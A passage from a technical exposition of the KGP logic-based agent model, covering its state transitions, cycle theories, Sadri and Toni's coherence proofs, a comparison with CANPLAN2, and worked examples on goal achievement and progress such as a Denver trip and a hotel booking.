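| Passive observation introduction (POI) | Whatever the environment sends | Adds records to KB₀ |
| Active observation introduction (AOI) | Effects of recent actions | Checks them and adds the results to KB₀ |
| Action execution (AE) | The selected actions | Carries them out and adds records to KB₀ and times to Σ |
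| State revision (SR) | The whole state and the current time | Removes goals and actions from the forest |

Goal introduction (GI) makes the most drastic change. When goal decision returns a set of goals, GI discards the entire forest, including plans and reactive goals, and starts a one-node tree for each new goal. An empty set therefore leaves the agent with no goals. GI changes nothing only if goal decision fails. Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may lose a useful plan when a new goal is the same as an old one. They describe a variant that keeps the old tree if the time constraints on the goal are equivalent.

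Reactivity does not change the non-reactive trees. The stated reason for this asymmetry is that a reactive goal may depend on the agent's chosen goals, but new reactive goals do not affect the chosen ones.

Plan introduction (PI) calls the planning capability if the leaf is a mental goal. If planning fails, the tree stays as it was. If the leaf is a sensing goal, PI adds an action to sense it no later than the time of the goal.

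Action execution (AE) passes the selected actions to the agent's body (its sensors and actuators). The body may fail to perform some of them, and AE records as executed only those the body performed. But performing an action does not guarantee its effect. In one of the paper's examples, an agent books a hotel room by e-mail after another agent has taken the last one. AE records the booking as executed, and if the designer's rule is that booking initiates having a room, the agent now believes it has one. Active observation can correct the mistake by checking the effect.

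State revision removes achieved goals, executed actions and anything that has timed out, along with everything below a removed goal. It also removes sensing actions that no longer serve a purpose. If one part of a plan times out before it is achieved or executed, revision removes its siblings too. The parent goal, if it remains, becomes a leaf again, and the agent can make another plan for it.

### Selecting inputs

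PI, SI, AOI and AE need inputs, which selection operators supply:

- Goal selection returns one leaf goal. Neither the goal nor any of its ancestors may have timed out or be achieved, and no child of an ancestor may have timed out.
- Action selection returns actions that the agent can carry out together now. None may have a precondition that the agent knows to be false, and the agent must not have executed any of them already. Their ancestors must be neither timed out nor achieved, and no child of an ancestor may have timed out.
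- Precondition selection returns preconditions that the agent does not know to be true, for actions that action selection could choose.
- Effect selection returns the effects of actions executed within the last ε units of time, where the designer sets ε.

The rule about the children of ancestors keeps the agent from working on a plan that has already failed, but it can also block a plan that is still achievable. Once the agent has sent its request at 7, Σ contains τ4 = 7, so no valuation gives the request a later time, and the request counts as timed out. If the same plan contained a second action, such as paying a deposit, the agent could not select it until state revision had removed the request. An agent whose cycle never ran state revision could not continue past the first action of any such plan.

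### Cycle theories and traces

A cycle theory determines which transition comes next. It is a logic program with priorities, like the one for goal decision, and the choice depends mostly on three of its parts.

Initial rules determine which transitions can come first. Basic rules determine which can follow a given transition. The rule

```
*PI(S′, G) ← AE(S, As, S′, t), G ∈ goal_selection(S′, now)
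```

means that after action execution has led to state S′, plan introduction may come next if goal selection finds a goal G. The star marks a possible next transition rather than an actual one. Behaviour rules rank the possibilities. For example, one rule prefers goal introduction to everything else when the forest is empty. The theory also declares all transitions incompatible, so that the agent makes only one at a time.

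The result is an operational trace, a usually infinite sequence

T₁(S₀, X₁, S₁, t₁), T₂(S₁, X₂, S₂, t₂), …

in which each transition Tᵢ takes the input Xᵢ and turns state Sᵢ₋₁ into Sᵢ at time tᵢ. A clock supplies the times, which always increase. The initial and behaviour rules select T₁. After that, the basic and behaviour rules select each transition given the one before it, the current state and the time. If several transitions are equally preferred, the agent chooses arbitrarily.

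Most other agent models repeat a fixed sequence instead. In 2003, Kakas and colleagues wrote the classic observe-think-act cycle as POI, RE, PI, AE, and showed how to express fixed cycles as cycle theories with unconditional priorities. A fixed cycle runs each of its transitions in turn, whereas a cycle theory can respond to circumstances. Fairness must then be proved or assumed, because the definition of a trace allows an arbitrary choice to go the same way every time.

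Changing the priorities changes the agent's character. In the 2003 report, a "cautious" agent senses preconditions before it acts, a "focused" agent prefers to continue the plan it has begun, and a "punctual" agent prioritizes whatever is urgent.

### The normal cycle

Kakas and colleagues give one cycle theory in detail, the normal cycle. An agent that begins with goals plans for them at once. An agent that begins with none follows this sequence:

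1. GI: adopt goals.
2. RE: react to them and to recorded events.
3. PI: plan for a goal.
4. SI: if a selected action has preconditions that need checking, add actions to sense them.
5. AE: execute actions until no more are available.
6. AOI: if the effects of an action need checking, observe them.
7. SR: remove what is achieved, executed or timed out.
8. Return to PI if there are goals left to plan for, and otherwise to GI.

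A passive observation interrupts this sequence and sends the agent back to GI. With the basic version of GI, this can prevent the agent from ever acting. If something new arrives each time the agent has just finished planning, and goal decision returns the same goals each time, the agent keeps discarding its plan and starting over.

The paper's appendix prints the main parts of the theory, but the printed rules do not cover all the runs that the paper describes. They allow only AE or SI to follow PI. Yet a plan for p2 may consist of only the two subgoals "have r1" and "have r2", with no action to execute and no precondition to sense. The agent then needs to plan again, which the printed rules do not allow, although the paper's example of a trip to Denver includes two PI steps in a row. The rules also do not let AE follow RE, so an agent whose only task is to send a reply cannot send it unless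 the reply has a precondition to check.

Passive observation is similarly missing from the conclusions of the printed rules, so under the definition of a trace it can never be the next step. Proofs about the normal cycle therefore need a few more rules and an assumption about when observations can occur.

The printed priorities also don't decide between GI and AE when, after state revision, the forest contains actions but no goal to plan for. Both are then possible, provided the rule for AE calls action selection (the paper prints goal selection there, evidently by mistake). If the arbitrary choice is GI and goal decision returns any set of goals, the agent loses the rest of its plan.

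### Earlier versions of the model

Most of the published proofs concern an earlier KGP model, with a different state. In 2003 and again in the 2004 paper by Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, *The KGP Model of Agency*, the state was a triple of knowledge, goals and plan. Goals and actions were in separate sets, and each goal or action named its parent. Bracciali, Demetriou and colleagues, in *The KGP Model of Agency for Global Computing* (2004), moved the time constraints into a store of their own. They differ from the 2008 version in several respects:

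| | Bracciali and colleagues, 2004 | Kakas and colleagues, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| State | Knowledge, goals, plan, time constraints | Records, forest, time constraints, times of actions |
| Times of goals | An observation that a goal holds can fix its time | Stay open |
| Another agent's action takes effect | When the agent observes it | When the other agent performed it |
| Temporal reasoning | By abduction: ℓ must have an abductive answer and its negation must have none | By derivation from the event calculus |
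| Clearing out | Goal revision and plan revision, two transitions | State revision |

The example of p2 appears in the earlier papers too, with a window from 5 to 10.

The two versions also differ in how long an agent stays committed to a goal. In the 2003 version, goal revision dropped a mental goal as soon as the planning capability could find no plan for it, which resembles Rao and Georgeff's single-minded strategy. State revision in the 2008 version has no such test, so the agent keeps the goal until the goal times out, goal introduction replaces it, or someone else brings it about. If the goal has no deadline, the agent may keep it forever.

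Bracciali and colleagues proved that the procedures in their implementation are sound for the earlier version. Any plan that their planning procedure returns satisfies the definition of planning, but the theorem does not guarantee that the procedure will find a plan when one exists. They proved similar results for temporal reasoning, goal decision and the PI transition.

*Declarative agent control* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2004) uses cycle theories to verify that agents are interruptible, but it too uses the earlier version of the model. Sadri and Toni's 2006 paper also predates the new state. The 2008 paper leaves implementing the revised model to future work.

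How well an earlier result carries over depends on the definitions its proof uses. Both versions plan with nearly the same abductive program, so the proof that planning is sound should need only small changes. The theorem about temporal reasoning does not carry over directly, because the 2008 definition is different. Results about when an agent drops a goal need new proofs for state revision.

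## Coherence: no effort on expired or achieved goals

A KGP agent's forest can contain achieved and timed-out goals, because other transitions may come before the state revision that removes them. *Coherence Properties of the KGP Model* (Sadri and Toni, 2005) proves that, in the meantime, the agent does not plan for something it already has or carry out an action that can no longer help. The paper is a short note written for the SOCS project in March 2005, and it uses the earlier version of the model.

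### The three propositions

By a "plan for a goal", Sadri and Toni mean everything below that goal in its tree. They proved the following:

- Pointless effort: the agent never tries to execute an action that has timed out, or one that belongs to a plan for a goal that has timed out or that the agent believes achieved. Likewise, it never tries to plan for a goal that has timed out or that it believes achieved, or for a goal that belongs to a plan for such a goal.
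- Incompatible times: if the time constraints do not allow certain actions all to happen at time τ, the agent never selects all of them for execution at τ.
- Incompatible preconditions: if two planned actions have preconditions that the agent's planning rules declare incompatible, the agent never tries to execute both at the same time.

### Why the agent avoids pointless effort

The proof relies on the selection functions, which do not select actions and goals that have expired or that serve an achieved goal. The proof for actions is as follows.

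1. Suppose the agent executes action a at time τ. Some rule of its cycle theory must have made action execution possible at τ, with a in the input.
2. Every rule that makes action execution possible has a condition that the input be the non-empty set returned by action selection at τ. So action selection returned a.
3. Action selection returns only actions that the constraints allow at τ and that have no timed-out or achieved goal above them. So a is not pointless in any of the ways listed.

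The argument for planning is the same, except that it uses goal selection instead of action selection. Sadri and Toni list seven rules of the normal cycle to support step 2. Five lead to action execution and two to plan introduction, and each calls the corresponding selection function.

The proof doesn't use priorities, so it holds for every behaviour profile the project defined. A cautious agent and a punctual agent rank the possible transitions differently, but both call the same selection functions before they plan or act. Profiles can also add their own preferences, such as taking the most urgent action first. In the 2003 version of the model, Kakas and colleagues restricted these preferences to choosing among items that the basic selection functions had already selected.

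The results hold only for profiles that keep the selection conditions, although Sadri and Toni conclude that they hold for any profile. If a designer added a rule that let the agent act straight after an alarm, without calling action selection, step 2 would fail. The rules for an agent's first transition need the same conditions.

The proof carries over to the 2008 version almost unchanged, because that version's selection operators apply the same tests to a goal's ancestors. Unlike the 2005 definition, however, the 2008 definition does not let an agent act at the deadline itself.

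### Actions that cannot happen together

The proposition about incompatible times follows from the last requirement of action selection, that a single valuation must satisfy all the time constraints and place every selected action at τ. For example, when the agent adds an action to check a precondition, it also adds the constraint that the check come before the action that needs it. No valuation can place both at τ, so the agent cannot select them together.

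The proposition about incompatible preconditions takes one more step. Suppose the delivery robot may drive only with its tray locked and can hand over the parcel only with its tray open. The designer adds this constraint to the planning rules:

```
assume_holds_at(locked, T), assume_holds_at(open, T) ⇒ false
```

When the robot plans to drive at T₁ and hand over the parcel at T₂, it assumes that the tray is locked at T₁ and open at T₂. These assumptions would violate the constraint if the two times were equal, so the planner adds T₁ ≠ T₂ to the time constraints. The proposition about incompatible times then applies. This is enough to prevent the actions from coinciding, because the clock advances between transitions and two actions can share a time only within one execution step.

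The proof assumes that a single planning step produced both actions. If the robot plans the drive for one goal and the handover for another, the later planning step must take the earlier action into account. The 2008 definition of planning ensures this because it assumes that everything already in the forest will happen or hold.

The constraint also covers only assumptions. If a robot can derive from its records that the tray is locked, it may not need to assume it, and then the constraint would not apply. Writing the constraint with holds_at fixes this, because holds_at covers both derived and assumed facts. Finally, the proposition leaves out reactive actions because plan introduction does not produce them.

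### The error in action selection

While working on the proposition about incompatible times, Sadri and Toni found a mistake in the definition of action selection in SOCS's 2003 report on the computational model. The project explored two corrections, and the note uses a corrected definition.

Sadri and Toni do not describe the mistake, but an earlier definition, from Kakas and colleagues in June 2003, suggests what it may have been. It tests each action separately and returns all that pass. Suppose the robot plans to check a door at t₁ and drive through it at t₂, with t₁ < t₂. At time 5, both actions can still happen later, so both pass and the function returns them together. But they cannot both happen at 5, so the proposition is false for this definition. The 2005 definition avoids the problem by requiring one valuation for the whole set.

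The proposition follows from the corrected definition in one sentence. It was useful mainly because trying to prove it exposed the mistake. A test that never put two such actions in the same plan might have missed it.

### A free museum ticket

Kakas and colleagues give an example in which an outside event makes a plan unnecessary. A businessman's personal agent wants a ticket for a state-run museum by time 10 and plans to buy one:

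```
have ticket          time τ1
├── have money       time τ2
└── buy ticket       time τ3

C:  τ1 ≤ 10,  τ2 = τ3,  τ3 < τ1
```

At time 6, the agent receives a message that the museum sent at time 5. The message announces that it is European Heritage day and state-run museums are giving free tickets to anyone who walks in. The designer has written a rule that this announcement initiates having a ticket, so the agent can derive that it has a ticket at every time after 5, unless something ends this.

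State revision runs at time 8. With τ1 = 6, all the constraints can be satisfied and the agent can derive that it has a ticket at time 6, so the goal counts as achieved. State revision deletes the goal and the two nodes below it.

The agent would not have bought a ticket between 6 and 8 either. At time 7 the purchase may still be in the forest, and the constraints still allow it, but action selection does not choose it because the goal above it already counts as achieved. State revision removes such actions from the forest, but the selection functions guarantee coherence whether or not revision has run.

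Now suppose that at time 7 the museum withdraws its offer and the agent records that it no longer has a ticket. Because the goal held at 6, state revision deletes it at 8, even though there is still time to buy a ticket. The agent is coherent under Sadri and Toni's definition, but it gets no ticket unless goal introduction adds the goal again.

### An agent that does nothing is coherent

All three propositions are safety properties, because any violation happens at one particular step. The proofs therefore only have to show that no step can violate them, and they need no fairness assumption.

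But an agent that never plans or acts also satisfies all three propositions, and a slip in the 2005 definition makes an agent nearly that idle. In words, Sadri and Toni require that no ancestor of a selected action be achieved, but their formula tests every goal whose parent is an ancestor of the action, including the action's siblings. In the museum example, "have money" is a sibling of "buy ticket", so once the agent has the money, the formula prevents it from ever buying the ticket. An agent that followed the formula literally would still be coherent, because the formula also tests the action's ancestors. The 2008 definition tests only the ancestors, as intended.

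A coherent agent can still waste a lot of effort. It may plan more actions than a goal needs and carry out all of them before the goal is achieved. Goal introduction can also make it throw away a half-finished plan. As further work, Sadri and Toni wanted planning to produce minimal plans and goal introduction to reuse partial ones. They also thought it very likely, but did not prove, that an agent never adopts a plan it believes will fail.

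The propositions also concern only what the agent believes it has achieved, not whether KGP agents in fact reach their goals. A coherent agent drops its plan and ends up without a ticket if the message about free tickets is a hoax, and it pays for a ticket it could have had for free if the message is true but never arrives.

### Dropping goals in CANPLAN2

Sadri and Toni knew of no similar results. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) proves a related result for CANPLAN2, a programming language for belief-desire-intention agents. Sardina and Padgham designed the language to prevent agents from pursuing achieved or impossible goals, as agents written in its predecessors, CAN and CANPLAN, sometimes did.

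A CANPLAN2 goal has the form Goal(φₛ, P, φ_f). It tells the agent to use program P to make φₛ true and to give up if φ_f becomes true. The robot's goal might be Goal(delivered, carry_parcel, office_closed). In each cycle, the agent

1. executes one step of one of its intentions, or ends an intention that can go no further and is pursuing no such goal;
2. takes in all waiting events, including sensor readings;
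3. updates its goals until no update applies, which includes dropping every goal whose success or failure condition it now believes.

Sardina and Padgham call an agent single-minded if it has no active goal whose φₛ or φ_f it believes. This is a condition on one state, whereas Rao and Georgeff's strategy of the same name is a condition on whole runs. Sardina and Padgham prove that an agent that starts out single-minded is single-minded after every cycle, in any environment, because the third step keeps dropping goals whose φₛ or φ_f the agent believes until none are left.

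CANPLAN2 removes achieved and impossible goals from the agent's state, whereas a KGP agent may keep them for a while but does not work on them. The KGP result therefore needs no assumption about the starting state. A KGP goal becomes impossible when its time constraints can no longer be met, but a CANPLAN2 goal counts as impossible only when the agent believes the failure condition that the programmer wrote. If the programmer forgot that the office might move to another building, the robot may keep looking for it.

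An agent could also satisfy the theorem by dropping goals too readily. Sardina and Padgham therefore proved a second theorem, which lists every reason an agent may drop a goal of this form. In their example, an agent has the goal of quenching its thirst and has adopted the subgoal of buying a can of soda, but the shop has sold out of soda and has only bottled water. An agent written in AgentSpeak, an older language, may drop the goal of quenching its thirst altogether, and a CANPLAN agent may wait indefinitely for more soda. A CANPLAN2 agent drops the soda subgoal and buys the water.

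Under the second theorem, the agent may drop a goal if

- it believes the goal achieved, or believes its failure condition;
- it believes the same of a higher-level goal that this one served;
- it can make no progress on the goal but has another way to pursue a higher-level one; or
- the goal was part of a planning task that turned out to have no solution.

No such theorem could hold for KGP agents with the basic version of goal introduction, which can discard any goal.

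The two theorems together do not guarantee that the robot delivers the parcel. If the robot is stuck and has no alternative, it keeps the goal and waits, possibly forever. It may also restart a plan that it can always carry out but that never achieves the goal. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that this second case may be overcommitment.

### Conflicting goals and SR-APL

CANPLAN2 agents also adopt goals without checking whether they conflict with existing ones. A robot whose goals are to have its tray locked and to have it open could lock and unlock the tray in turn. It would still count as single-minded, because each goal is unachieved when the robot starts work on it. Sardina and Padgham suggest also requiring that a new goal not conflict with any active goal, but they leave open what counts as a conflict. Sadri and Toni's propositions would not rule out this behaviour either, because they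 only exclude executing incompatible actions at the same moment.

Khan's language SR-APL does have a consistency requirement, which covers adopted plans as well as goals. A robot whose goal is to keep its tray locked until it reaches the office could not adopt a plan that opens the tray in the corridor, even if the plan never required the tray to be open and locked at the same time. Applying this requirement involves working out how whole plans fit together over time, whereas action selection in KGP tests only the actions of a single moment.

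## Goal achievement in KGP agents

A coherent agent need not achieve any goals. In the abstract of *A Formal Analysis of KGP Agents*, Sadri and Toni report that they formalise goal achievement and prove that a KGP agent needs some of its components to achieve goals effectively. The abstract does not name those components.

The definitions that Kakas and colleagues published in 2008 are enough to work out which components matter for achieving goals and why. The arguments below are derived from those definitions and are not Sadri and Toni's theorems. Any proof that an agent achieves its goals has to be conditional, because an agent may have a goal that no action can bring about. The worked example of a trip to Denver shows what the conditions are.

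### A ticket and a visa

A businessman's personal agent has the goals of getting a plane ticket from Madrid to Denver and a visa for the United States. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must have the ticket before time 12. The designer has specified that buying a ticket online initiates having one, and that the preconditions for buying online are an internet connection and airlines that sell tickets to Denver online.

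The agent does not know whether either precondition holds, and it can do nothing to bring them about. It plans the purchase anyway, on condition that both hold at the time:

```
have ticket               time τ1
├── buy online            time τ2
├── connection on         time τ3
└── Denver sold online    time τ4

C:  τ1 < 12,  τ2 < τ1,  τ2 = τ3 = τ4,  τ2 > time of planning
```

To get the visa, the agent must apply to the embassy in Madrid with an address in the United States. The agent makes having an address a subgoal and later plans to achieve it by booking a hotel in Denver.

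### Three repairs to the definitions

If we apply the printed definitions literally, the trip can go wrong in three places.

1. The agent knows that the businessman has no US address. To make the address a subgoal, the planner has to assume that he has one at some future time. But fluents persist by default, so the agent's records also imply that he has none at that time. This violates the constraint that a fluent and its negation cannot both hold, so the planner rejects the plan. The same conflict arises if the agent plans for the ticket while it knows that it has no visa, because planning assumes that the agent will achieve every other goal in the forest. Adding a rule that an assumed fluent ends its own negation removes both conflicts.
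2. Sensing introduction adds a check of the connection and the constraint that the check come before the purchase. Action selection then asks only whether some valuation satisfies the constraints and puts the purchase at the present moment. At time 7, a valuation can put the check at 6, even though the agent never carried it out, so the agent may buy first and check later. Action selection should also require that every action not yet executed have a time no earlier than the present.
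3. When the agent carries out a check, it records the result and the time, but not that it executed the check. To state revision, the check then looks like a part of the plan that timed out before the agent got to it, so state revision deletes the purchase too. Recording each answered check as executed solves this.

### The trip step by step

With these repairs and a clock that advances by one between transitions, the slowest schedule that still meets the ticket's deadline starts at time 5. The visa has no deadline here.

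| Time | Transition | What the agent does | What success depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | PI | Plans the online purchase | A plan exists and the planner finds it |
| 6 | SI | Adds a check for each precondition | The designer listed every precondition |
| 7 | AE | Carries out both checks | Both return an answer, and the answers are correct |
| 8 | SR | Removes the finished checks | Revision comes in time |
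| 9 | AE | Buys the ticket | The connection is still on, and buying does produce a ticket |
| 10 | SR | Drops the ticket goal | Nobody cancels the ticket before the trip |
| 11 | PI | Plans to apply for the visa, with the address as a subgoal | The application requires nothing else |
| 12 | PI | Plans to book a hotel | The agent knows of a hotel that takes bookings |
| 13 | AE | Books the hotel | The hotel has a room and accepts the booking |
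| 14 | AE | Applies for the visa | The embassy grants it |
| 15 | SR | Drops the visa goal | The agent is right to believe it has the visa |

The constraints permit a purchase at 10, but the agent cannot carry out a planned action at the last permitted moment, so it must buy by 9. If its cycle theory puts planning for the visa between the revision at 8 and the purchase, the agent has to start at 4.

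Kakas and colleagues outline the same trip without the revision at 8. Under their definition of action selection, the finished checks would then block the purchase, just as the taxi request blocked the deposit.

The agent also needs answers to its checks, but the sensing function may return nothing for some fluents. An unanswered check stays in the forest, and the agent can repeat it. The repaired action selection does not allow the purchase before the check, so if no answer ever comes, the agent never buys.

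### What the agent can guarantee

We can now separate the conditions for believing that the goal is achieved from the conditions for achieving it. Suppose that the planner returns the plan above, both checks come back positive, the agent's body performs the purchase at 9, and goal introduction does not discard the plan in the meantime. Then the agent believes at 10 that it has a ticket:

1. Action execution adds the record that the agent bought the ticket at 9.
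2. By the designer's rule, buying initiates having a ticket.
3. No record made at 9 ends this fluent, so the agent derives that it has a ticket at 10.
4. Setting τ1 = 10 satisfies all the constraints, so the goal counts as achieved.

This argument doesn't depend on what the airline does, so every step would still be correct if the airline's website lost the order. To conclude that the businessman has a ticket, we need further premises: the rule about buying is true, the designer has left out no precondition, the sensors gave correct answers, both preconditions held from 7 to 9, and nobody cancelled the order.

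The agent can recover when its body fails to perform an action. For example, if the body cannot perform the purchase at time 8, the agent does not record it, the purchase stays in the forest, and the agent can try again at time 9. The agent cannot recover this way when the body performs the action but the action has no effect.

### Removing planning, sensing or state revision

An agent that lacks any one of the three components considered here can still achieve some goals, but it sometimes fails where the full agent would succeed.

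Without plan introduction, the ticket goal stays in the forest with nothing below it until it times out at 11. The agent can still get a ticket if someone gives it one, as in the free museum ticket example, or if a reactive rule directly triggers an order. In another of the paper's examples, a railway station's agent needs no planning to answer questions about trains, because its reactive rules specify each reply.

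Removing sensing makes it easier for the agent to believe it has succeeded, but makes that belief less likely to be true. The agent can still buy a ticket without sensing, because action selection rules out an action only if the agent knows that a precondition is false, and this agent knows nothing about the connection. It can also plan as late as 8 and buy at 9, whereas the full agent has to start by 5. But if airlines do not sell tickets to Denver online and the body sends the order anyway, the agent wrongly believes that it has a ticket.

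Without state revision, the finished checks stay in the ticket plan and permanently block the purchase. The agent can still get the visa. The booking is below the address in the tree, not beside the application, so a finished booking does not block it. An agent that lacks both sensing and state revision can buy the ticket too, since it has no finished checks to remove. Whether an agent needs state revision depends on the shape of its plans.

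None of the three components helps the agent change plans when a precondition turns out to be false. If the check at 7 shows that the connection is off, the agent does not buy. It may check again, but state revision keeps the plan until the purchase times out at 10, when it is too late to make another. Goal introduction could help by clearing the forest earlier so that the agent can plan afresh, although it might choose the same plan again. A more direct solution is a reactive rule that makes the agent order by phone if the connection is off and it still plans to buy online. With such a rule, the agent could react at 8 and order at 9. In their 2005 note, Sadri and Toni suggested examining how far reactivity can repair plans in this way.

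### The hotel with no room

The hotel booking is a harder case for the definition of "achieved". As in the earlier example, another agent may take the last room before the e-mail arrives. The hotel may also ignore the booking because the e-mail contains no credit card number.

Suppose the e-mail booking at time 13 fails in one of these ways. The agent still records it as executed, and from 14 on it derives that the businessman has an address in Denver. It applies for the visa with that address, and at 15 its rules imply that it has the visa. Both beliefs are false, but state revision drops both goals, so the agent has no goal left that would make it try again.

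Active observation is meant to catch such mistakes. Suppose the agent checks the booking at time 14, before applying, and learns that there is none. If the rules for "clipped" and "declipped" include the correction that makes an observation take effect at once, the agent never derives that it had an address. The address remains an open subgoal, and the agent can try another hotel.

A check at 15 does not have the same result, even if the agent has not yet applied for the visa. The agent now knows that it has no address at 15, but it still derives that it had one at 14. That is enough for the subgoal to count as achieved, and the following happens:

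1. Goal selection does not return the address, because it counts as achieved.
2. State revision deletes the address and the booking below it, but keeps the visa application.
3. Action selection does not return the application, because the agent knows that it has no address.
4. Goal selection does not return the visa either, because it still has the application below it.

The agent is stuck with nothing left to plan or execute, so goal introduction comes next in the normal cycle. If goal decision returns the visa goal again, the drastic form of goal introduction lets the agent recover by discarding the old tree and making a new plan. The new address must hold at a time later than the new planning step, so the false belief about time 14 no longer matters.

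The normal cycle also tends to check the effects of actions too late. It executes actions until none are available and only then observes their effects, so the agent applies for the visa at time 14 and makes its first check at time 15. A designer can avoid this with a priority rule that puts active observation ahead of further actions after any booking.

Another remedy is to state when the goal must hold. Suppose the businessman arrives at time 30 and the top-level goal is to have a room at exactly 30. Then the goal cannot count as achieved before 30, whatever the agent believes. Once state revision has removed the executed booking, the goal is a leaf again. Each time the agent selects the goal, the planner checks whether the agent's records still imply a room at 30. If they do, the plan is empty. If the agent has since learned that there is no room, it makes a new booking.

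Checking effects has other limits:

- Once the time limit for effect selection has passed, the agent no longer asks about the booking. A hotel that cancels later can still send a message, which the agent records by passive observation.
- Sensing may return nothing, in which case the agent keeps believing that the action worked.
- The agent checks only the effects that its rules mention. A designer who does not know that bookings lapse without a card number will not write a rule that leads the agent to check for one.
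- The effect it checks may only be a substitute for the one that matters. Kakas and colleagues describe an agent that wants to open a browser and tests its internet connection by trying to reach Skype. This does not show that the airline's website works.
- A check can come too early. If the hotel takes an hour to process bookings, the agent may conclude that the first one failed and book a second room.

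### Success among several agents

Many of the conditions for the trip concern other agents, such as the airline, the hotel and the embassy. *On Modelling Multi-agent Systems Declaratively* defines a successful agent as one whose desires all appear in its mental state. A simple way to extend this is to call a group successful if every member is. We can call a successful group robust if the remaining members would still be successful after any one of them left.

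The railway station example has three agents. The businessman's agent wants to know when a train from Rome arrives and asks the station's agent. The station's agent does not know and refuses. A central office later tells it the arrival time, so when the businessman's agent asks again, it gets an answer.

Only the businessman's agent has a desire here, so the group is successful once that agent knows the arrival time. For this to happen, the agent must ask a second time, since the station's agent does not volunteer the information. The group is not robust, because without the central office the station's agent would refuse every request.

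A second office helps only if the station's agent trusts it, because under the designer's rule the station's agent gets information from a message only if the sender is trustworthy. If it trusts both offices, the group can still succeed without one of them. The group still needs the station's agent, unless the businessman's agent has someone else to ask.

Robustness in this sense, like success, depends on what the agents believe. If the central office sends the wrong arrival time, the businessman's agent is still successful by the definition. Similarly, if two agents e-mail the same hotel for its last room and neither checks, both will believe they have it. The group is then successful, and remains so if either agent leaves, even though only one of them can have the room.

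## Progress towards goals

Progress is improvement, over an agent's lifetime, in how far it has met its goals. This can mean three things:

- the agent has achieved more goals;
- the agent has carried out more of its plan;
- the world is closer to the state that the goal describes.

A delivery robot can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Suppose it has delivered one of three parcels, and the office for the second is ten metres away behind a locked door. Its plan is to take a lift to the basement, cross the basement, take another lift up and hand over the parcel. After two actions it has completed half of its plan, but it is sixty metres from the office and has still delivered only one parcel.

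The share of a plan that a KGP agent has completed can also fall while the agent is doing well, because the agent plans in stages. For example, if a plan consists of one action and one subgoal, the agent is halfway through once it has carried out the action. If it then works out that the subgoal takes three actions, it has completed only one action out of four.

"Improvement" is ambiguous too. It can mean that things never get worse, which is a safety property, or that they eventually get better, which is a liveness property. A robot that stays in its dock satisfies the safety property, because the number of parcels it has delivered never falls.

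### How far a KGP agent's welfare can improve

In the abstract of *A Formal Analysis of KGP Agents*, Sadri and Toni report results on how much the welfare of KGP agents improves during their lifetime. The abstract does not include their measure of improvement or the conditions under which it occurs. The rest of the analysis of KGP agents here is derived from the 2008 definitions and does not reproduce Sadri and Toni's theorems.

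We can measure an agent's progress by counting every goal that it has ever believed achieved, including those that state revision has since deleted from its forest. This number cannot fall, but it is only informative if the agent has no reason to change its mind later. The agent's own actions and its observations of fluents never change what it believes about earlier times, but another agent's action takes effect from the time when it was performed, even if the agent learns of it later. So only a late report of another agent's action can overturn the belief that a goal held at some past time. For example, suppose the agent's goal is to have a hotel room at exactly time 30. At 31 it believes that it had one, and state revision deletes the goal. At 35 it learns that the hotel cancelled the booking at 28. It can no longer derive that it had a room at 30, but the goal has already been deleted.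 If the agent never receives such late reports, the set of goals that it believes it has achieved can only grow.

This result means that the number of achieved goals does not fall. The proportion can still fall, because the agent may adopt new goals faster than it achieves old ones. For the number to rise, the agent needs everything it needed to buy the plane ticket, including enough time to carry out its plan before goal introduction discards it.

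### Returning home with a low battery

Kakas and colleagues illustrate goal decision with the businessman's agent, which runs on a handheld device. If he has finished work and is not at home at time T, one rule gives the agent the goal of returning home before T + 6. If the battery is low, another rule gives it the goal of recharging before T + 2. Recharging has priority, and the agent cannot do both at the same moment. The result of goal decision at time 1 depends on the circumstances and on how strictly the designer defines incompatible goals:

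| Circumstances | When two goals count as incompatible | Goals returned |
|---|---|---|
| Battery fine | either definition | home before 7 |
| Battery low | if they clash for every permitted choice of times | home before 7, recharge before 3 |
| Battery low | if they clash for at least one permitted choice | recharge before 3 |
| Battery low, and a part to replace before 5 | if they clash for at least one permitted choice | none: goal decision fails |

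Under the looser definition, the agent keeps both goals because it could recharge at 2 and be home at 3. In the last row, recharging and replacing the part are equally urgent, so neither takes priority.

When goal decision fails, goal introduction leaves the forest unchanged, so an agent already returning home continues. Kakas and colleagues justify this by saying that the old goals may still be credulously preferred. But in this case returning home is not credulously preferred, because recharging is incompatible with it and outranks it.

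In the third row, the agent discards its plan for getting home, which makes sense if it then recharges. But if times are whole numbers, the recharging goal times out before the agent can plan for it. The agent adopts this goal at 1, and it must hold before 3, so at 2 the goal has no permitted time left in the future. While the battery stays low, each further goal introduction produces another recharging goal that times out in the same way. Unless a reactive rule makes it recharge, the agent neither recharges nor goes home.

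A plan with a single action and nothing to check needs a window of at least six units. The agent adopts the goal at T, runs reactivity at T + 1, plans at T + 2 and acts at T + 3. Since it cannot act at the last permitted moment, the constraints must also allow the action at T + 4 and the goal at T + 5. The rule for returning home has a six-unit window.

That rule has a different problem. It sets no earliest time for the goal to hold. Suppose the agent got the businessman home at 50 and adopts the goal again at 100. The new goal is to have returned home before 106, and the agent can derive that he had returned home at 51. The goal therefore counts as achieved immediately, and the number of achieved goals goes up by one while he is still at the office. To prevent this, the designer can require the goal to hold after T and specify that leaving home ends the fluent.

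### Messages that keep arriving before the first action

With that correction, we can trace how a stream of messages stops the agent from ever acting, because the normal cycle returns to goal introduction after each message. Suppose the battery is fine and the plan for getting home is one action, taking a taxi, with no precondition to check.

| Time | Transition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GI | Goal: home after 1 and before 7 |
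| 2 | RE | Nothing to react to |
| 3 | PI | Plan: take a taxi |
| 4 | POI | An advertisement arrives |
| 5 | GI | Plan discarded; goal: home after 5 and before 11 |
| 6 | RE | Nothing to react to |
| 7 | PI | Plan: take a taxi |
| 8 | POI | Another advertisement arrives |
| 9 | GI | Plan discarded; goal: home after 9 and before 15 |

The businessman has finished work but is still not at home, so goal decision returns the same goal each time. If an advertisement arrives at every fourth step, the agent repeats these four steps forever and never takes a taxi.

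Each new goal has a deadline four units later than the last, so the agent never misses a deadline. The agent also satisfies all of Sadri and Toni's coherence propositions.

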